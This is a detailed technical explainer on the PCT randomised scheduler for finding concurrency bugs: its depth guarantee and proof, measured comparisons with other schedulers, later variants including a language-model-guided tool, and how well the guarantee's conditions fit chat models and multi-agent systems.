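A biased coin makes some bugs easier to find but others harder. If it picks Thread 1 90% of the time and m is 98, the chance of finding this bug rises to about one in 38,000. But the program also has a mirror-image bug, in which Thread 2 sets b to 0 before Thread 1 checks it. If Thread 2 has as many steps as Thread 1, the chance of finding that bug falls to 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

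A scheduler that flips a coin at every step needs a hundred irrelevant flips to all come out the right way. PCT makes only n + d − 1 random decisions in a run, however long the program is. In this example, with d = 1, it puts the two threads in a random order and runs the first one to the end. Each order exposes a different bug, so every run finds one of the two, and PCT finds each one half the time.

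### The algorithm

PCT needs an upper limit n on the number of threads, an upper limit k on the number of steps, and the depth d of the bugs to look for. At any moment, a thread is either enabled, meaning that it can take a step, or blocked, meaning that it is waiting for something such as a lock. Each run works as follows:

1. Put the threads in a random order and give them the priorities d, d + 1, and so on up to d + n − 1. Higher numbers mean higher priority.
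2. Draw d − 1 step numbers k₁, k₂ and so on, each independently and uniformly from 1 to k. These are the priority change points.
3. At every step, run the enabled thread with the highest priority.
4. After step number kᵢ, lower the priority of the thread that has just run to d − i.

The lowered priorities lie between 1 and d − 1, so a thread that reaches a change point drops below every thread that hasn't reached one. (The paper's informal description lowers the priority to i, while the pseudocode and the proof use d − i. The guarantee is the same either way, because the change points are independent draws from the same range and their numbering is arbitrary.)

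For the counter, n is 2, k is 6 and d is 2. Suppose Thread 1 gets priority 3 and Thread 2 gets priority 2, so Thread 1 goes first. If the change point is step 1, Thread 1 loads 50 and drops to priority 1, below Thread 2. Thread 2 then runs all three of its steps and writes 51. Thread 1 continues with the 50 in its register and also writes 51. A change point at step 2 has the same effect. With any later change point, Thread 1 finishes before Thread 2 starts and the counter correctly ends at 52.

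Two of the six possible change points therefore trigger the bug. The same is true if Thread 2 goes first, so PCT finds the lost update in a third of its runs. Flipping coins works better on such a short program, but PCT's chance of finding a bug falls far more slowly as programs get longer.

With d = 1 there are no change points, so one thread always finishes before the other starts, and PCT would never find the lost update. Testers usually don't know a bug's depth in advance, so Burckhardt and colleagues' tool picks d at random. If it picks the right depth in a fraction w of its runs, the guaranteed chance of finding the bug per run is w times what it would be with d set correctly.

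### The theorem

For any bug of depth d in a program with at most n threads and at most k steps, one run of PCT triggers the bug with probability at least

1/(n × kᵈ⁻¹).

At depth 1 this is 1/n. In the ordering bug, that is the probability that PCT gives Thread 1 the lowest priority. Thread 1 then runs only when every other thread is blocked or finished, so it can't create t before Thread 2 reads it. Ranking Thread 2 above Thread 1, which happens with probability 1/2, isn't always enough when there are more than two threads. Suppose Thread 2 has to wait for a message from Thread 3 before it reads t. If the priorities run Thread 2, Thread 1, Thread 3 from highest to lowest, Thread 2 is blocked at first, so Thread 1 runs next and creates t in time, and the bug doesn't occur.

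The proof uses a more precise definition of depth. A directive is a list of d rules. Rule i names an event bᵢ and a set of other events that must all happen before it. The events b₁, b₂ and so on must also happen in that order. A directive guarantees a bug if it meets two conditions:

- A scheduler that follows it never gets stuck. Until the run is over, there is always some enabled thread whose next step breaks no rule.
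- Every complete schedule that follows it triggers the bug.

The depth of the bug is the number of rules in the shortest directive that guarantees it. For the lost update, b₁ is Thread 2's write, which must wait for Thread 1's addition, and b₂ is Thread 1's write, which must wait for b₁. Depth therefore counts the events that the scheduler must delay. A rule that makes one event wait for a thousand others still adds only one to the depth.

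### The stability condition

A scheduler can apply rules about events only if it can identify which event a thread is about to perform. The paper therefore requires event labels to be stable, meaning that if a thread's next event is e, it remains e after any other thread takes a step.

Ordinary threads satisfy this condition because, as Won's slides explain, each has its own registers and its own program counter, which records the next instruction. Other threads can change the shared memory, and so the value a thread reads in its next step, but not which instruction that step carries out. Once Thread 1 has computed 51 and is about to write it to the shared counter, it will still be about to write 51 however long Thread 2 runs.

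Stability applies only to the next event. In the flag example, Thread 1 can't change Thread 2's next step, which is the flag check, but it can affect whether Thread 2 then reads t. This is why control flow can increase a bug's depth without violating stability.

The paper also requires each label to belong to a single thread and appear at most once in a run, and each thread's first step to have no label. The last requirement lets a scheduler detect every labelled event one step before it happens.

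### The proof

PCT has no knowledge of the directive. Burckhardt and colleagues compare it with an imaginary scheduler that does know it, which they call the directed scheduler. It draws the same random priorities and change points as PCT, and it always runs the enabled thread with the highest priority. The difference is in when it lowers priorities. If the thread that has just run has bᵢ₊₁ as its next event, the directed scheduler immediately lowers that thread's priority to d − i, unless it has done so already. It uses the change points only to check its luck, and it gives up if either of these checks fails:

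- At the start, the thread that performs b₁ must have the lowest initial priority, which is d.
- Each time the directed scheduler lowers a priority to d − i, the number of steps taken so far must equal kᵢ.

**If all the checks pass, the directed scheduler triggers the bug.** A thread about to perform b₁ has priority d, one about to perform b₂ has priority d − 1, and so on. By stability, each thread stays at its event while it waits.

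Suppose the directed scheduler is about to break a rule for the first time, by running event bᵢ too early. Since a directive never leaves a scheduler stuck, another enabled thread must have a next step that breaks no rule. The directed scheduler passed over that thread, so that thread must have a lower priority than the one at bᵢ. Only a thread that has reached a later event on the list, bⱼ, can have such a low priority. If it has already performed bⱼ, it did so before bᵢ, and the scheduler broke a rule earlier. If it is still waiting at bⱼ, its next step would break a rule too. Both cases are contradictions, so the directed scheduler never breaks a rule, and the schedule it produces triggers the bug.

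**If all the checks pass, PCT produces the same schedule as the directed scheduler.** The two schedulers start with the same priorities. The directed scheduler lowers a priority to each value from d − 1 down to 1 exactly once, and the checks ensure that it does so at the change points. PCT lowers the same thread to the same priority at the same moment, so the two schedulers pick the same thread at every step.

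**All the checks pass with probability at least 1/(n × kᵈ⁻¹).** The random order puts the right thread last with probability 1/n. After that, the directed scheduler's behaviour no longer depends on chance, because it uses the change points only for checking. Each kᵢ therefore has one correct value, and a random draw from 1 to k hits it with probability 1/k. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply to 1/n × (1/k)ᵈ⁻¹. This completes the proof, because PCT triggers the bug whenever the checks pass.

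PCT can also find a bug in ways that the proof doesn't count. For the counter, there are 12 combinations of initial order and change point. The proof guarantees a chance of 1/12 because it counts only the combination in which Thread 1 goes first and drops in priority after its addition, but four of the 12 lose an update. For some bugs, the guarantee equals the actual probability. With two threads, PCT finds the ordering bug behind a flag only if Thread 1 goes first and its priority drops immediately after it sets the flag. The probability of this is exactly 1/(2k), so nobody could prove a better general bound for PCT.

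*Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) explains the same result in terms of families of schedules. PCT in effect samples from a family that covers every possible order of any d events. For this, n × kᵈ⁻¹ schedules are enough. When d is small, that is a tiny fraction of the nᵏ schedules the program might have.

### A worked example

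Dryad is a Microsoft system for running data-processing programs in parallel. One of its components had a bug of depth 2, in which the program used a piece of memory after releasing it. Burckhardt and colleagues' test of this component had 5 threads and 9,631 steps.

These steps are synchronisation operations, such as taking a lock, through which threads can affect one another. Interrupting a thread in the middle of a private calculation has the same effect as interrupting it just before its next synchronisation operation. PCT therefore needs to place change points only at these operations, which makes k several orders of magnitude smaller than the number of instructions.

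The guaranteed chance of finding the Dryad bug is 1/(5 × 9,631), or one in 48,155 per run. We can put this into the run-count formula for plain repeated testing, with the guaranteed chance in place of p:

N ≈ 3.0 × 48,155 ≈ 144,000 runs for a 95% chance of detection.

The same program shows how quickly the cost grows with depth.

| Bug depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of detection |
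|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 in 48,155 | 144,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 464 million | 1.39 billion |
| 4 | 1 in 4.47 trillion | 13.4 trillion |

Each additional constraint multiplies the number of runs by roughly k, so the guarantee is practical at depth 2 but requires very many runs at depth 3. Only one thread may be enabled for long stretches of a run, and leaving out these stretches reduces the effective k, because a change point there is wasted. Burckhardt and colleagues did this for Dryad, which reduced the effective k to 1,990 and the requirement to about 30,000 runs. In practice, PCT found the bug far more often than either figure implies.

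The 95% applies to each bug separately. If the program had ten bugs of depth 2, 144,000 runs would have at least a 95% chance of finding any particular one, but possibly a lower chance of finding all ten. About 255,000 runs would be enough for a 95% chance of finding them all, because each bug would then have at most a 0.5% chance of being missed.

### What the guarantee requires in practice

The values of n and k must be true upper limits. Overestimating k only weakens the guarantee, but underestimating it can invalidate the guarantee, because PCT then never places a change point near the end of a run. Testers rarely know k beforehand, so they estimate it. Burckhardt and colleagues' prototype counts the steps in each run and uses that number for the next one. Shuttle, a library for testing Rust programs, counts the steps in an initial run and raises its estimate whenever a later run is longer.

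Small changes to the algorithm can also affect whether the proof applies. At each change point, Shuttle drops the running thread below all the others, including any it dropped earlier. *Fray* (2025), a paper on a testing tool for Java programs, describes PCT in the same way. This makes no difference with a single change point, but with two or more, the proof no longer applies as it stands. Shuttle may drop the thread waiting at b₃ before the thread waiting at b₂. The proof then needs the thread at b₂ to run first, but that thread has the lower priority because it was dropped more recently.

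Strict priorities can make a program hang. Some threads wait by repeatedly checking a variable instead of blocking, so they stay enabled. If such a thread has the highest priority, the thread it is waiting for never gets to run. Burckhardt and colleagues' prototype looks for threads that seem to make no progress and occasionally lowers their priority. The theorem doesn't account for these extra priority changes, so they can reduce the chance of finding a bug to slightly below the guaranteed value.

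PCT also has to detect a failure when it occurs. It relies on crashes, checks that programmers have written into the code, or separate bug detectors. A schedule that silently corrupts a file counts as a clean run unless a check or detector catches the corruption.

The guarantee covers only the order of the threads' steps. The tester has to supply the program's input, and 144,000 runs on one input provide no guarantee about another. Burckhardt and colleagues call finding the right inputs a challenging open problem and rely on the large collections of stress tests programmers have already built. Hardware can also cause variation that a thread scheduler doesn't control. Gong and colleagues found that 27.5% of the Linux kernel bugs appear only with specific interrupts, which are signals from devices that make the processor stop what it is doing. If the interrupt never arrives, a scheduler that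 controls only threads could run such a program indefinitely without triggering the bug.

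## How do the randomised schedulers compare in practice?

The theorem gives PCT's chance of finding the hardest bug of a given depth. To see how PCT does on real bugs, Burckhardt and colleagues ran it a million times on each of six programs, with a new random seed each time. They compared it with two common methods. Stress testing runs the program under heavy load and leaves the schedule to the operating system. The other pauses threads at random, here with a probability of 1 in 50 at each synchronisation operation.

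### Measured and guaranteed rates

| Program | Bug depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Measured with PCT | Measured with random pauses | Measured with stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Splash-LU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Splash-Barnes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4916 | 0.0101 | 0.0074 |
| Pbzip2 | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.701 | 0 | 0 |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 |
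| Dryad | 2 | 0.00002 | 0.164 | 0 | 0 |

The Dryad bug appeared in 16.4% of runs, about 7,900 times the guaranteed rate. At 16.4%, 17 runs give a 95% chance of finding the bug, compared with 144,000 runs at the guaranteed rate. For the work-stealing queue, a list of tasks from which idle threads take work, the bug appeared at only about six times the guaranteed rate.

The measured rate for Splash-Barnes fell 0.0084 below the guarantee. Over a million runs, random variation in that rate is only about 0.0005, so chance does not explain the shortfall. Burckhardt and colleagues attribute it to the extra priority changes that stop a waiting thread from hanging the program.

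### Why PCT usually beats its bound

Many bugs, like the lost update, can appear in more ways than the proof counts. In the two-lock deadlock, a change point anywhere between a thread's first and second lock is enough to trigger the bug, whichever thread the scheduler interrupts. A test may also run the same faulty code many times.

Adding threads or tasks to the work-stealing queue lowers the guaranteed chance of finding the bug, because it increases n or k. But when Burckhardt and colleagues increased the number of threads from 2 to 65, the measured rate went up, because each new thread that tried to take a task was another opportunity for the bug to occur. Increasing the number of tasks from 4 to 64 had little effect on the measured rate.

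The researchers' tool also found the bug in Pbzip2, a file-compression program, more often than the bound guarantees, but for a different reason. The bug appears when one thread releases a lock after the main thread has deleted it but before the main thread ends the program. The tool always delays the main thread just before it exits, so the second constraint is always met. The bug therefore behaves as if it had depth 1, for which the guaranteed chance of finding it with four threads is 0.25.

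### Which steps to count

The bounds in the table already use a much smaller k, because the tool counts only synchronisation operations, which include system calls, lock operations and any access to shared memory that no lock protects. A separate detector must identify the unprotected accesses. If it misses one, PCT never places a change point there and may be unable to trigger a bug that depends on it.

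The effective k counts the steps in each phase of the program separately and leaves out stretches where only one thread can run. For the work-stealing queue, this reduces k from 1,488 to 75. With k = 75, the formula would give a guaranteed chance of 1/(2 × 75), or 0.0067, which is more than three times the measured rate. The effective k therefore can't simply replace k in the theorem, so the table of guaranteed rates uses the full k. The figure of about 30,000 runs for Dryad is best treated as an estimate because it relies on the effective k.

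At depth 1, k has no effect on the guarantee. With d set to 1, the researchers found a previously unknown bug in a development version of Firefox with 12 threads and 38.4 million synchronisation operations, and another in Internet Explorer with 25 threads. This setting guarantees a 1 in 12 chance of finding a depth-1 bug in Firefox and a 1 in 25 chance in Internet Explorer. For a depth-2 bug in Firefox, the guarantee would be 1 in 461 million.

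The PCT paper also compares PCT with CHESS, a Microsoft tool that searches schedules systematically. CHESS needed about 200 runs to find the bug in the work-stealing queue and about 1,000 to find the one in Dryad, while PCT found them on its 6th and 35th runs. But these are single searches, and they fit poorly with the measured rates. At a rate of 0.002, PCT would need 500 runs on average to find the queue bug, more than CHESS needed.

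### An independent comparison

In 2016, Thomson, Donaldson and Betts, in *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers*, published a much broader test. They collected 49 programs with known bugs and gave each method 100,000 runs per program, or 10,000 for two slow programs. Besides PCT, they tested four methods:

- **Depth-first search** works through all schedules, changing the latest decisions first.
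- **Preemption bounding** first tries every schedule that never interrupts a thread able to continue, then every schedule with one such interruption, and so on.
- **Delay bounding** starts with threads taking turns in a fixed order and gradually allows more departures from it.
- **Random choice** picks any enabled thread at every step, like the coin-flipping scheduler.

| Method | Bugs found (out of 49) |
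|---|---|
| PCT with d = 3 | 48 |
| PCT with d = 2 | 46 |
| Delay bounding | 45 |
| Random choice | 43 |
| Preemption bounding | 38 |
| Depth-first search | 33 |
| PCT with d = 1 | 24 |

PCT with d = 3 found every bug that the other methods found, plus three more. However, those three were in test programs that copy others but use more threads. Delay bounding found the same bugs in the versions with fewer threads, so the two methods tie if the copies are excluded.

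The success of random choice surprised Thomson and colleagues, who had included it only as a simple baseline after a reviewer suggested it. It did well partly because many of the bugs were easy to find. In 18 programs, more than half of the random runs failed, and in eight of those programs every random run failed. For five of the eight, depth-first search tried every possible schedule and all of them failed, so their bugs aren't concurrency bugs under Burckhardt and colleagues' definition.

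Random choice interrupts threads constantly, so it also suits bugs that need an interruption but don't depend much on where it happens. To trigger the bug in one program with two threads and about ten steps, the scheduler had to interrupt the first thread and later return to it. Random choice triggered this bug more often than PCT with d = 3. Thomson and colleagues suspect that PCT's second change point often had no effect. For example, if the first change point lowers Thread 1 to priority 1 and the second lowers Thread 2 to priority 2, Thread 2 still has the higher priority and keeps running.

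The opposite happened in Ferret, a program that searches for similar content. Its bug appears only if a thread stops early and stays stopped until the others have finished. Random choice almost always picks the thread again too soon, and missed the bug in all 100,000 runs. PCT found the bug because a thread that has dropped in priority stays behind the others.

No method found the bug in the program safestack, which reportedly takes at least five interruptions to trigger. Thomson and colleagues ran PCT another 100,000 times with d = 6 and still did not find it. They did reproduce the bug with a different tool, using random choice, after 75,058 runs.

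### What a worst-case bound is worth

Thomson and colleagues also calculated how many failing runs the theorem promised for each program. For one version of the work-stealing queue, it promised fewer than one in 100,000 runs at depth 2, but PCT produced 4,829. The promise was below one for most programs at depths 2 and 3, yet PCT found most of their bugs. (The researchers didn't know the true depths, so they assumed that a bug's depth was the smallest d with which PCT found it.)

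The bound therefore predicts search time poorly. No standard multiplier would correct it, because the measured rate was thousands of times higher than the bound for Dryad, six times higher for the work-stealing queue and no higher for the Splash programs. The bound is also a poor guide to which method will find the most bugs. Random choice has no useful guarantee for bugs of low depth, but it found more bugs than preemption bounding and almost as many as delay bounding.

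The bound becomes useful when all of a tester's runs pass. Any remaining bug might be as easy to trigger as Dryad's, or it might be like the ordering bug behind a flag, which PCT triggers with exactly the guaranteed probability. The bound covers both cases, but measured rates come only from bugs that somebody has found. The rate of 0.164, for example, is for a bug that Burckhardt and colleagues already knew about.

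Preemption bounding can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on probability. Once it has tried every schedule with at most two interruptions, any remaining bug on that input must need at least three. However, the search has to finish, which may be impossible for a large program. Of the 45 bugs that preemption or delay bounding found in the comparison, 44 needed no more than two interruptions.

### Successors to PCT

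Later researchers have tried to make the bound larger, the runs faster or the theorem applicable to other kinds of systems.

| Scheduler | What it changes | What its guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel PCT (2012) | Runs most threads at the same time | Threads, steps and depth, as in PCT |
| Variable bounding (2012) | Concentrates on a few shared variables | Variables and threads involved in the bug, and depth |
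| PCT for distributed systems (2018) | Gives priorities to chains of events | Number of events that can be mutually unordered, total events and depth |
| Partial order sampling (2018) | Redraws priorities when operations conflict | Number of events and conflicts between them |
| PCT for weak memory (2023) | Also chooses which earlier write a thread reads | Reads between threads, and how old the values are |
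| Selectively uniform random walk (2025) | Favours threads with more steps left | Number of possible orders of the selected events |

All six have a mathematical guarantee, but they don't all promise a minimum chance of finding a bug of low depth.

**Parallel PCT.** PCT runs one thread at a time, so it leaves the other cores of a multicore processor idle. In *Multicore Acceleration of Priority-Based Schedulers for Concurrency Bug Detection*, Nagarakatte, Burckhardt and colleagues (2012) observed that the scheduler needs strict control only over the threads it is holding back, which are the thread with the lowest initial priority and any whose priority has dropped at a change point. The other threads can run in parallel. Parallel PCT keeps PCT's guarantee, and its tests ran about five times as fast on an eight-core machine.

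**Variable bounding.** Bindal and colleagues' method relies on the idea that most concurrency bugs involve only one or two variables. As a simplified example, suppose a program makes 10,000 accesses, spread evenly over 100 shared variables, and a bug of depth 3 involves just one variable. PCT has to place two change points correctly among 10,000 steps, which has a 1 in 100 million chance of success. A scheduler could instead pick a variable at random and place both change points among its 100 accesses. It has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right variable and then a 1 in 10,000 chance of placing the change points correctly. Its overall chance is 1 in a million, 100 times higher than PCT's. At depth 2, with a single change point, the two methods do equally well.

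**PCT for distributed systems.** Computers in a distributed system communicate by sending messages, and a bug may depend on the order in which the messages arrive. There may be no fixed set of threads to prioritise. Kulahcioglu Ozkan and colleagues' algorithm instead groups events into chains, in which each event can happen only after the one before it, and gives the priorities to the chains. It has to build the chains while the system is running, without knowing which events will come next, so it may create more than necessary.

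Let w be the largest number of events of which none has to come before another. The algorithm then needs at most w² chains, and with k events in total, its chance of finding a bug of depth d is at least

1/(w² × kᵈ⁻¹).

With w = 5 and 1,000 events, the guarantee for a bug of depth 2 is one in 25,000 per run.

**Partial order sampling.** Many schedules differ only in the order of unrelated steps and so behave identically. Behaviour depends on the order of conflicting operations, which access the same memory and include at least one write. *Partial Order Aware Concurrency Sampling* (Yuan, Yang and Gu, 2018) gives each thread a random priority. After each step, the scheduler draws a new priority for the thread that just ran and for any thread whose next operation conflicts with that step. This guarantees a minimum probability for every possible ordering of the conflicting operations. Since these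 probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the minimum has to be tiny when there are many orderings. Unlike PCT's guarantee, this one is no stronger for bugs of low depth.

**PCT for weak memory.** On real processors, a thread may briefly read an older value after another thread has written a new one, so some failures do not appear in the schedules considered so far, where every thread reads the latest value. *Probabilistic Concurrency Testing for Weak Memory Programs* (Gao, Chakraborty and Ozkan, 2023) extends PCT to these cases with a scheduler that also chooses at random which of the recent writes a thread reads. Depth is then the number of times one thread must read a value from another to trigger the bug.

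**Selectively uniform random walk (SURW).** Choosing threads by coin flip doesn't make all schedules equally likely. Zhao, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Selectively Uniform Concurrency Testing*, correct this by choosing each thread with a probability proportional to the number of steps it has left. In the lost-update example, each thread has three steps, so the chance that Thread 1 takes all of its steps first is

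3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/20.

Each of the other 19 schedules also has a probability of 1/20. Since 18 of the 20 schedules lose an update, this method finds the bug in 90% of runs, compared with 75% for coin flips and 33% for PCT with d = 2.

A long program has too many schedules for uniform sampling to work on all its steps, so SURW makes only the orders of a selected set of events equally likely. The proof that these orders are equally likely requires correct counts of the selected events. SURW relies on a heuristic (a rule that often works but has no proof) to select events that matter to the bug.

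### Controlled schedulers for Java and Linux

A scheduler can control the order of a program's steps only if it can intercept them, which is difficult in large existing systems. Thomson and colleagues left out eight programs because their tool couldn't control features such as network communication and multiple processes.

*Fray* controls thread scheduling in Java programs and can run random choice, PCT, partial order sampling or SURW. On 53 programs with known bugs, Fray using random choice found 70% more bugs than Java PathFinder, an older systematic tool, and 77% more than a mode of the debugger rr that deliberately varies the schedule. Random choice is the simplest of the four algorithms, so this comparison mainly shows the value of controlling the schedule. Fray also found 18 bugs when run on 2,664 existing tests from Kafka, Lucene and Guava, three widely used Java projects.

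Xu, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrency Fuzzing of the Linux Kernel with eBPF*, did something similar for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. eBPF is a Linux feature that lets developers load small programs into a running kernel after an automatic safety check. Since Linux 6.12, such a program can decide which task runs next. The researchers' tool, SECT, runs the tasks in each test one at a time and adds points where it can switch between them, mainly around accesses to shared memory. To save time, it uses each added point with a probability of only 10%, so it may miss a bug in one run that it could find in another.

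SECT also generates the inputs, which are sequences of requests to the kernel. Xu and colleagues gave it and two other tools 48 hours to find ten known bugs and repeated the search 20 times. SECT found eight of the bugs at least once with random choice, and seven with either PCT or partial order sampling. Syzkaller, the most widely used kernel testing tool, found five, and SegFuzz, an earlier tool for concurrency bugs, found one.

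The differences between the three SECT versions and Syzkaller are less clear than these totals suggest. Random choice beat PCT because of a single bug, found in one of the 20 searches. Random choice also found three bugs that Syzkaller missed, but two of them appeared in only one search each. Syzkaller found some of the other bugs much more reliably, including one that appeared in ten of its searches but only one of SECT's. SECT spends much of its time trying different schedules for the same input, so it tries only about half as many inputs as Syzkaller.

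SECT has a clearer advantage when the tester already has the right input, needing on average 11.4 times fewer attempts than the ordinary Linux scheduler to reproduce a bug. For two bugs, however, PCT did worse than random choice. Xu and colleagues suggest that PCT may delay some tasks for too long, because kernel code may rely on every task running fairly soon. In separate searches of recent kernels, they found eight previously unknown bugs, and developers have confirmed or fixed at least six of them.

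### Letting a language model propose the constraints

PCT's proof relies on an imaginary scheduler that is given the ordering constraints that trigger the bug. *REINS* describes a tool in which a language-model agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, tries to work out those constraints. The agent examines which variables the threads share, reads the relevant code and proposes how a bug might occur. It then writes a plan that lists a few events in order, along with any values that variables must have at the time. The scheduler tries to follow the plan and chooses at random among threads that the plan doesn't restrict. If the program does not fail, the agent can use the results to revise the plan.

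One bug it found was in SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The program keeps a table of code blocks and a separate flag that shows whether the table contains anything. The main thread removes the last block but pauses before setting the flag to false. A second thread adds a new block and sets the flag to true. The main thread then sets the flag to false, although the table is no longer empty. When the second thread next tries to access memory outside the permitted range, the program skips a safety check and crashes.

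The agent's first plan required only that the second thread set the flag before the main thread did. Every run followed this plan, but none crashed, because the second thread corrected the flag before the program relied on it. The agent's second plan triggered the crash by putting four events in order and requiring the flag to be true just before the main thread changed it.

The researchers compared the tool with other schedulers on 52 mostly small programs with one bug each, and on RaceBench, a set of larger programs with 1,500 inserted bugs. Each method had five hours per program or program variant. RFF, one of the baselines, steers the search towards runs in which threads read values from writes in new combinations.

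| Method | Bugs in the 52 programs | Bugs in RaceBench (out of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| REINS | 48 | 769 |
| SURW | 46 | 731 |
| RFF | 47 | 645 |
| PCT with d = 10 | 43 | 489 |
| Random choice | 35 | 439 |
| PCT with d = 3 | 44 | 413 |

The agent-guided tool's lead over SURW on RaceBench is small. It found more bugs in seven of the 15 base programs, SURW found more in another seven, and they tied on one. The researchers ran each method only once, so a repeat could change the order. The tool also did poorly on bugs that require a variable to reach a particular value through a long series of thread switches. No method found much more than half of the bugs, partly because some need a specific input that the researchers did not supply.

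The results for PCT are another reason not to choose settings by their worst-case bounds. PCT's guaranteed chance of finding a bug is far lower with d = 10 than with d = 3, but it found 76 more RaceBench bugs with d = 10. Random choice also beat PCT with d = 3 on RaceBench, although random choice did much worse on the smaller programs.

Using an agent reduces the number of runs but makes the search slower. On the 52 programs, the agent-guided tool found 48 bugs, each within about 100 controlled runs, while the other methods sometimes needed thousands. But it typically took about seven minutes to find a bug, 100 to 1,000 times longer than the other methods. On the larger programs, it processed between 5.7 million and 153 million input tokens per program variant. The researchers suggest using fast random scheduling first and leaving the harder bugs to the agent. On five variants of one program,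 random choice alone found 30 bugs, all of which were among the 68 that the agent-guided tool found.

The tool found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have fixed the three in SpiderMonkey. It has no probabilistic guarantee, because nobody can put a lower bound on the chance that the agent will propose the right constraints. The scheduler may also abandon a plan if the program stops making progress. If the tool finds nothing, a tester can still run PCT, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's guesses, on the same program and input.

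## Do AI systems meet the conditions of the depth guarantee?

PCT's theorem applies to any system that meets its conditions, even if that system isn't an ordinary program. The table shows which conditions hold for one response from a chat model and which hold for an agent that uses tools.

| Condition | One chat response | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|
| Every run has the same input | Met if the tester fixes the prompt | Met if files, accounts and websites also start in the same state |
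| The schedule determines everything else | Not met, because the model samples its tokens | Not met, because sampled tokens and tool replies vary too |
| The tester knows upper limits on threads and steps | Met, with one thread and a maximum length | Met if the tester caps steps and parallel calls |
| A few constraints are enough to trigger the failure | Unknown | Plausible for faults in timing, unknown for most others |
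| Events are stable | Not met if the constraints concern tokens | Met for messages already sent, but not for the agent's next action |
| The failure test recognises the failure | Usually depends on a judge | Exact for some actions, otherwise depends on a judge |

A single chat response has one thread, so its steps have only one possible order and PCT has nothing to randomise. Runs differ in their choice of tokens instead. Burckhardt and colleagues represent a program as the set of schedules it allows, so the schedule alone determines whether a bug appears. A model that samples its tokens can fail in one run and behave well in the next under the same schedule.

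Threads and steps are easier to limit. A developer can cap the length of a response or the number of tool calls, but the guarantee then covers only failures within the cap. For example, a test that stops an agent after 50 steps gives no guarantee about a failure at step 200.

The failure test can be exact when a log records the failure directly. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for agents that share data, defines a race as two agents reading the same version of an item and both writing to it without reading it again. A program can detect this from the log of requests without judging what the agents wrote. Deciding whether the resulting text still makes sense does require a judge, and the model judges used in the paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

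### One changed token can alter every later step

To apply depth to sampled text, a tester would have to replace ordering constraints with constraints on what the model writes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because the probabilities for each token depend on the prompt and all the text the model has written so far. If one token changes, the model computes every later token from a different text.

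PCT's proof relies on a waiting thread keeping the same next step, but an AI agent's steps can change between runs. Suppose a coding agent is about to change the structure of a database at step 30, and a tester wants to see what happens if the connection fails at that moment. In the next run, the agent words its plan slightly differently at step 2 and makes a backup first. Step 30 is now part of the backup, and the agent may never make the original change.

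A small chance of divergence at each step adds up over a long run. If each step has a 95% chance of going the same way as before, a new run matches the old one for 30 steps 21% of the time and for 100 steps 0.6% of the time. These figures somewhat understate how often runs match, since an agent can word a step differently and still take the same action. But *ChainFuzzer* (2026), a paper on testing agents that combine several tools, notes that the exact sequence of tool calls can vary even when the inputs are similar.

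Fixing the random seed makes identical runs repeat each other, but it doesn't restore stability. After a change, the model applies the same random numbers to different probabilities, so the outcome can differ. Many changes will still leave the outcome the same, but the theorem requires a rule that holds in every run, and a language model doesn't provide one.

### Testing the order of messages

The theorem fits much better when several agents or tool calls run at the same time, because their messages can arrive in different orders. According to *CoAgent* (2026), the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor run agents in parallel, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job.

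Some of the resulting bugs are ordinary concurrency bugs. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026) describes agents that act on a snapshot of their environment after the environment has changed. This resembles an atomicity violation of depth 2, because the change must come after the snapshot and before the action.

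Khan also tested LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph starts them together, and they take effect in the order they finish. The test task had five calls that needed to happen in order, from creating a database to opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several calls at once in all 30 turns, and they took effect in the wrong order in 22. Live traffic could therefore reach a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one call per turn and never had the problem.

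Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the experiment demonstrates the fault but does not measure how common it is. The fault is also easy to miss, because in every turn with several calls, the transcript listed the results in the order the model had requested, even when the calls had taken effect in another order. A failure test therefore has to check the database, not just the transcript.

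The traffic fault has depth 1, because it only requires traffic to start before the database exists. If PCT treats each of the five calls as a thread, each run has at least a one in five chance of triggering the fault, so 14 runs give a 95% chance of finding it. The actual chance per run is one in two, because a random order starts traffic before creating the database half the time, so five runs are enough for the same 95% chance.

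Messages between agents satisfy the stability condition. Once a subagent (an agent that does part of a job for a main agent) sends its report, the report's content stays the same until the scheduler delivers it, whatever the other agents do. The main agent's reaction to the report can vary, but the proof requires only the delivery to be stable. A framework that cancels or rewrites undelivered messages would break the condition. Reactions can still increase the depth of a failure, as control flow does in a program, because an agent that reacts differently may never send a later message that the failure depends on.

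Kulahcioglu Ozkan and colleagues' version of PCT for distributed systems suits this case because its guarantee depends on how many messages can be waiting for delivery at once, not on the number of agents. For example, a team of agents might exchange at most 200 messages, with at most five waiting at once.

| Depth of the failure | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
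| 1 | 1 in 25 | 74 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million |

If a run takes ten minutes, 15,000 runs would take about 104 days on one machine, or about a day on a hundred machines.

### Does the order make a difference?

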